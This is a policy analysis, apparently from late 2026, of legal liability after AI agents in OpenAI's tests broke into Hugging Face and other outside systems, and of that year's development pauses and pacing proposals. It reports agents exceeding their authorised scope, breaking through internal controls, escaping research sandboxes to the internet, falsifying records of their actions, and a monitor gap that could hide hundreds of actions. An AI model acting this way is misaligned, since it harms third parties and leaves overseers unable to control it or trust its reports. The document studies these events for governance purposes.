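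FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He argued that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. This is a good reply to a company that blames its model, but it doesn't fully apply to the Hugging Face attack, where the agents did something OpenAI had not told them to do.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The FTC does not seem to have announced one since. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported that month. The inquiry does not appear to have published any findings either.

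### Computer misuse and the problem of intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff do not seem to have intended to access Hugging Face, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The reasoning OpenAI published includes an agent's remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that before breaking in, it would be strong evidence against the employee and the company. No settled rule lets a court treat a model's written reasoning as the company's intention.

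A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents were breaking through internal controls, and ran the tests again two days later. That may show recklessness, but the Act's offences that require only recklessness about the damage still require intentional access. Hugging Face could sue under the same Act, but it would also have to prove intentional access. The Act also bars civil claims for negligently designed software.

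Australia's Criminal Code similarly requires that the person intend to access restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove a company's intention from a corporate culture that tolerated offences, so ignored warnings might be relevant. But they would still have to attribute the act to an employee, officer or agent of the company, and a software agent is probably not an "agent" in that sense. The Medicare breach also came before the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so OpenAI had received fewer warnings by then.

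The position would change if a developer learned that its agents were inside someone else's system and let them continue, because its staff would then have chosen, or nearly chosen, the access.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence requires no intent. A victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss the law will compensate. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping ExploitGym for two weeks after the June alert would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and that continuing carried a 10% chance of a breach costing outsiders $30 million. The expected harm would be $3 million, which is more than the cost of stopping, so continuing would have been careless.

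The warnings give Hugging Face a fairly good case. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate like this before, but that would have been more convincing in May than in July, because by July its staff had already found an administrator-level break-in.

The amount of compensation is less certain. US courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, which might include the cost of rebuilding servers and hiring investigators. A court could also reduce the award because the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Australia would have an even smaller claim, since the agent is not known to have taken patient data and the government called the impact relatively minor.

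Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the developer had been careful enough. In much of the US, a company that uses explosives must pay for the damage however careful it was. Testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off is similar in that the developer chooses to create the danger and outsiders can do little to avoid it. The objection is that developers use such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, and might test less if they had to pay for any damage. A court would also have to extend the rule to software, and it might prefer to leave that to legislators.

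### Who has to report a breach

Most laws on reporting data breaches apply to the organisation that holds the data, presumably because lawmakers did not expect the intruder to report the breach. These laws could require Hugging Face to warn its customers, but they are a poor basis for requiring OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so neither of OpenAI's breaches qualifies on that ground. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

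METR's evidence might support a report under that part of the definition, because about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified records of what the agents had done. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is far from a catastrophe. If the definition applied, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report to the state, but not to tell Hugging Face.

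## Pauses in 2026 and whether rivals followed

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that one developer could achieve little by slowing down alone. But later in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down without waiting for rivals to agree, mostly after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These pauses are a rough test of Anthropic's argument.

### What the developers stopped

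Pausing training delays the next model. Pausing release keeps a finished model from customers, but the developer can still use it, including for research on its successor. Pausing internal use prevents the developer from using it too, which matters most when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from customers.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | Stated reason | What ended it |
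|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public | Anthropic's own decision |
| Anthropic, June | Access to its newest models, on government orders | National security | Informal talks, within weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | OpenAI's own decision |
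| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks; outside cyber tests | To improve security and alignment | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Repairs, after OpenAI tested its defences |
| OpenAI, late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI cancelled the release |
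| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | To get better at detecting misuse | Still in force in early December |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

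OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Astra.

The two companies' summer pauses overlapped. Both had just discovered that their models had attacked outsiders during tests, which gave each a reason to pause regardless of what its rival did. The overlap therefore doesn't show that one followed the other.

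### OpenAI's eleven days in September

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the year because it covered internal use as well as training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and restarted training on 1 October.

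OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

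No rival seems to have announced a matching halt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped. Anthropic must have trained most or all of that model earlier, so the release shows only that the company kept selling models.

A rival would have had trouble matching OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A company that stopped on the same day and waited for that announcement would have been idle for 33 days, three times as long as OpenAI.

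OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The revenue figures do not establish the size of that cost. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion.

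If OpenAI had planned to grow steadily from $50 billion to $62 billion over October and November, it expected to add about $0.2 billion a day. If the pause delayed that growth by exactly eleven days, it would explain about $2 billion of the $12 billion shortfall. The Journal's sources blame the shortfall on the cool reception of a later model, GPT-6.2.

Customers' behaviour after the August pause also suggests that the quality of the models mattered more. OpenAI launched GPT-6 soon afterwards, and its share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose to nearly 60%. OpenAI's share fell back to the mid-30s after GPT-6.2. These figures cover only part of the market because they come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models.

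Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra might have cost more than either training pause. If the model had gone on sale in October and customers had liked it, OpenAI might have earned some of the missing revenue. But a model that acted beyond its authorised scope could also have driven customers away, and it is impossible to tell from the revenue figures which would have happened.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

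Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its current models remain on sale.

Amodei said that no incident or specific worry had prompted the six-week delay, and that he might extend it if he was not satisfied by January (HuffPost Greece, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

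Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic delayed the run. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. It still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in its prospectus would have carried legal risk.

Google did not visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). But investors learned of Anthropic's delay only on 26 October, when Google had probably already finished training most of those models. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November. A fairer test would be whether Google or OpenAI postpones a training run in the next few months.

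The cost to Anthropic is unknown for the same reason, since a late start to pretraining won't affect sales until the next model is late. Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against attributing the rise to the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

### What rivals copied

Rivals did follow Anthropic on a less demanding step than a pause. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same.

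Amodei believes this kind of influence comes partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible for a practice that is easy to adopt, but a competitor is less likely to give up six weeks of training to improve its recruiting.

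No developer is known to have stopped training because a rival had stopped. This fits Anthropic's argument but is weak evidence for it, because the pauses were short and rivals often learned the details late. The events of 2026 count against the stronger claim that a company cannot stop alone without seriously harming its business. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and remained one of the two leading developers, and Anthropic went public while it was delaying a training run.

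Short pauses may still do little good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week pause is about a ninth of a year, and the world as a whole gains even less time if competitors carry on.

### Proposals for slowing down together

Employees of AI companies had already called for a slower pace in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July. Amodei linked to it in September when he proposed his own plan, which has three steps:

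- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team continuing access like an employee's, so that it can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training methods. Governments should require companies to allow this.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments removing the legal obstacles.
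- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers time to make models safe and evaluators time to confirm it, not stopping training altogether. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks there is plenty to study, and that AI's growing ability to build AI is shortening the time available.

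In November he asked Congress for a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

A fixed wait between models slows development proportionally more as research gets faster. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each model and needs the latest model to start on the next. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days, an increase of 75%. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait quadruples the cycle to 120 days. Even if building took no time, the developer could complete only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait.

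The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The exemption for safety work could also be used to evade the rule. A new method for detecting errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable, and under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company itself decides whether that counts as safety work.

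OpenAI's proposal, published the same day as Amodei's, would require safeguards at each capability threshold and limit how much more capable than humans AI may become. Altman said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, so its plan would require much less of Congress than Amodei's.

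Anthropic also aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. By 15 January 2027 it aims to publish a policy framework on the pace of development, or explain why it has not, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework could clarify Anthropic's position, but it would not bind its rivals.

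### Permission to coordinate

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to train fewer models, customers might pay more for older ones, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's September plan therefore includes an antitrust waiver.

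Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plans would protect large companies from new ones that cannot bear the same burdens. This danger is real because an agreement that slows everyone also helps the leaders keep their positions.

A law could require the same wait without any agreement between companies. Amodei considers regulating all US frontier developers the most effective method, because it would also bind unwilling developers. An antitrust exemption would then be useful mainly until Congress passed such a law. Legislators could limit the exemption to safety standards and waiting periods, and exclude prices, customers and sales.

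In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Amodei partly agrees, writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". As quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause.

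In private, Anthropic had been promoting a less ambitious proposal in Congress, a draft bill that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale that California's SB 53 covers. It would also have overridden state rules on several safety subjects. Anthropic may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass, and after the leak one of its policy staff said the company would revise the section on state laws. Legislators still have reason to ask which version the company will support.

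### Checking a slowdown at home

A company has more reason to slow down if it can see that its rivals are too. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming that a training run has not begun, without revealing how it would work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi says neither it nor OpenAI has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer has good reason to guard a training method worth billions, but an evaluator confined to a few projects could miss a training run elsewhere in the company.

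The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to work as an evaluator. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to upset it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which partly funds METR, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Public funding would reduce this problem if the developer could not choose the evaluator.

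Evaluators would also need an agreed way to measure progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, which falls to about 5 if the probability improves to one in five.

Perplexity alone is probably a poor basis for a speed limit. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although almost three years separate them, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed that progress. Developers also divide text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and outsiders cannot reproduce the figures OpenAI published. OpenAI recommends using other tests alongside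 perplexity.

### Checking a slowdown abroad

Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He models one of the higher levels, a speed limit on self-improving AI, on the US–Soviet arms control talks known as SALT. The New Indian Express objects that the SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

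The newspaper also notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban excluded underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. By the same logic, a first agreement on AI should cover what each side can observe, such as cross-border incidents. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither side can use it to learn how fast the other is training.

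He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, to preserve the US lead while American developers slow down. The New Indian Express contrasts this with a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players. In one version, the leader is willing to pause but the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The laggard stops racing once it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This is an argument for sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China, although a two-player model leaves out most of what shapes a government's decisions.

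### The objections of Zuckerberg and the Trump administration

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a developer can hold back a model when it finds a problem. But Amodei argued in his September essay that AI is speeding up its own development and may leave developers too little time to find the problems.

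President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within days of the essay. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express offers one answer, taken from the economist George Stigler, that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. This explains the companies' behaviour whether or not the danger is real.

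Trump's stronger argument is about China. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, and Amodei himself says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each new American model added another 90-day delay and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear after about two generations and a twelve-month lead after about four.

Amodei replies that export controls and better security can slow China, and that the US lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. His case is stronger the more Chinese developers rely on copying American models rather than making the next advances themselves, because slower American progress would give them less to copy. China's Global Times rejected his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that Beijing would not readily slow down in return.

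The administration has not opposed every delay. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government was willing to restrict American companies when it saw a threat to national security, but it acted case by case and published no rules that rivals could use to plan.
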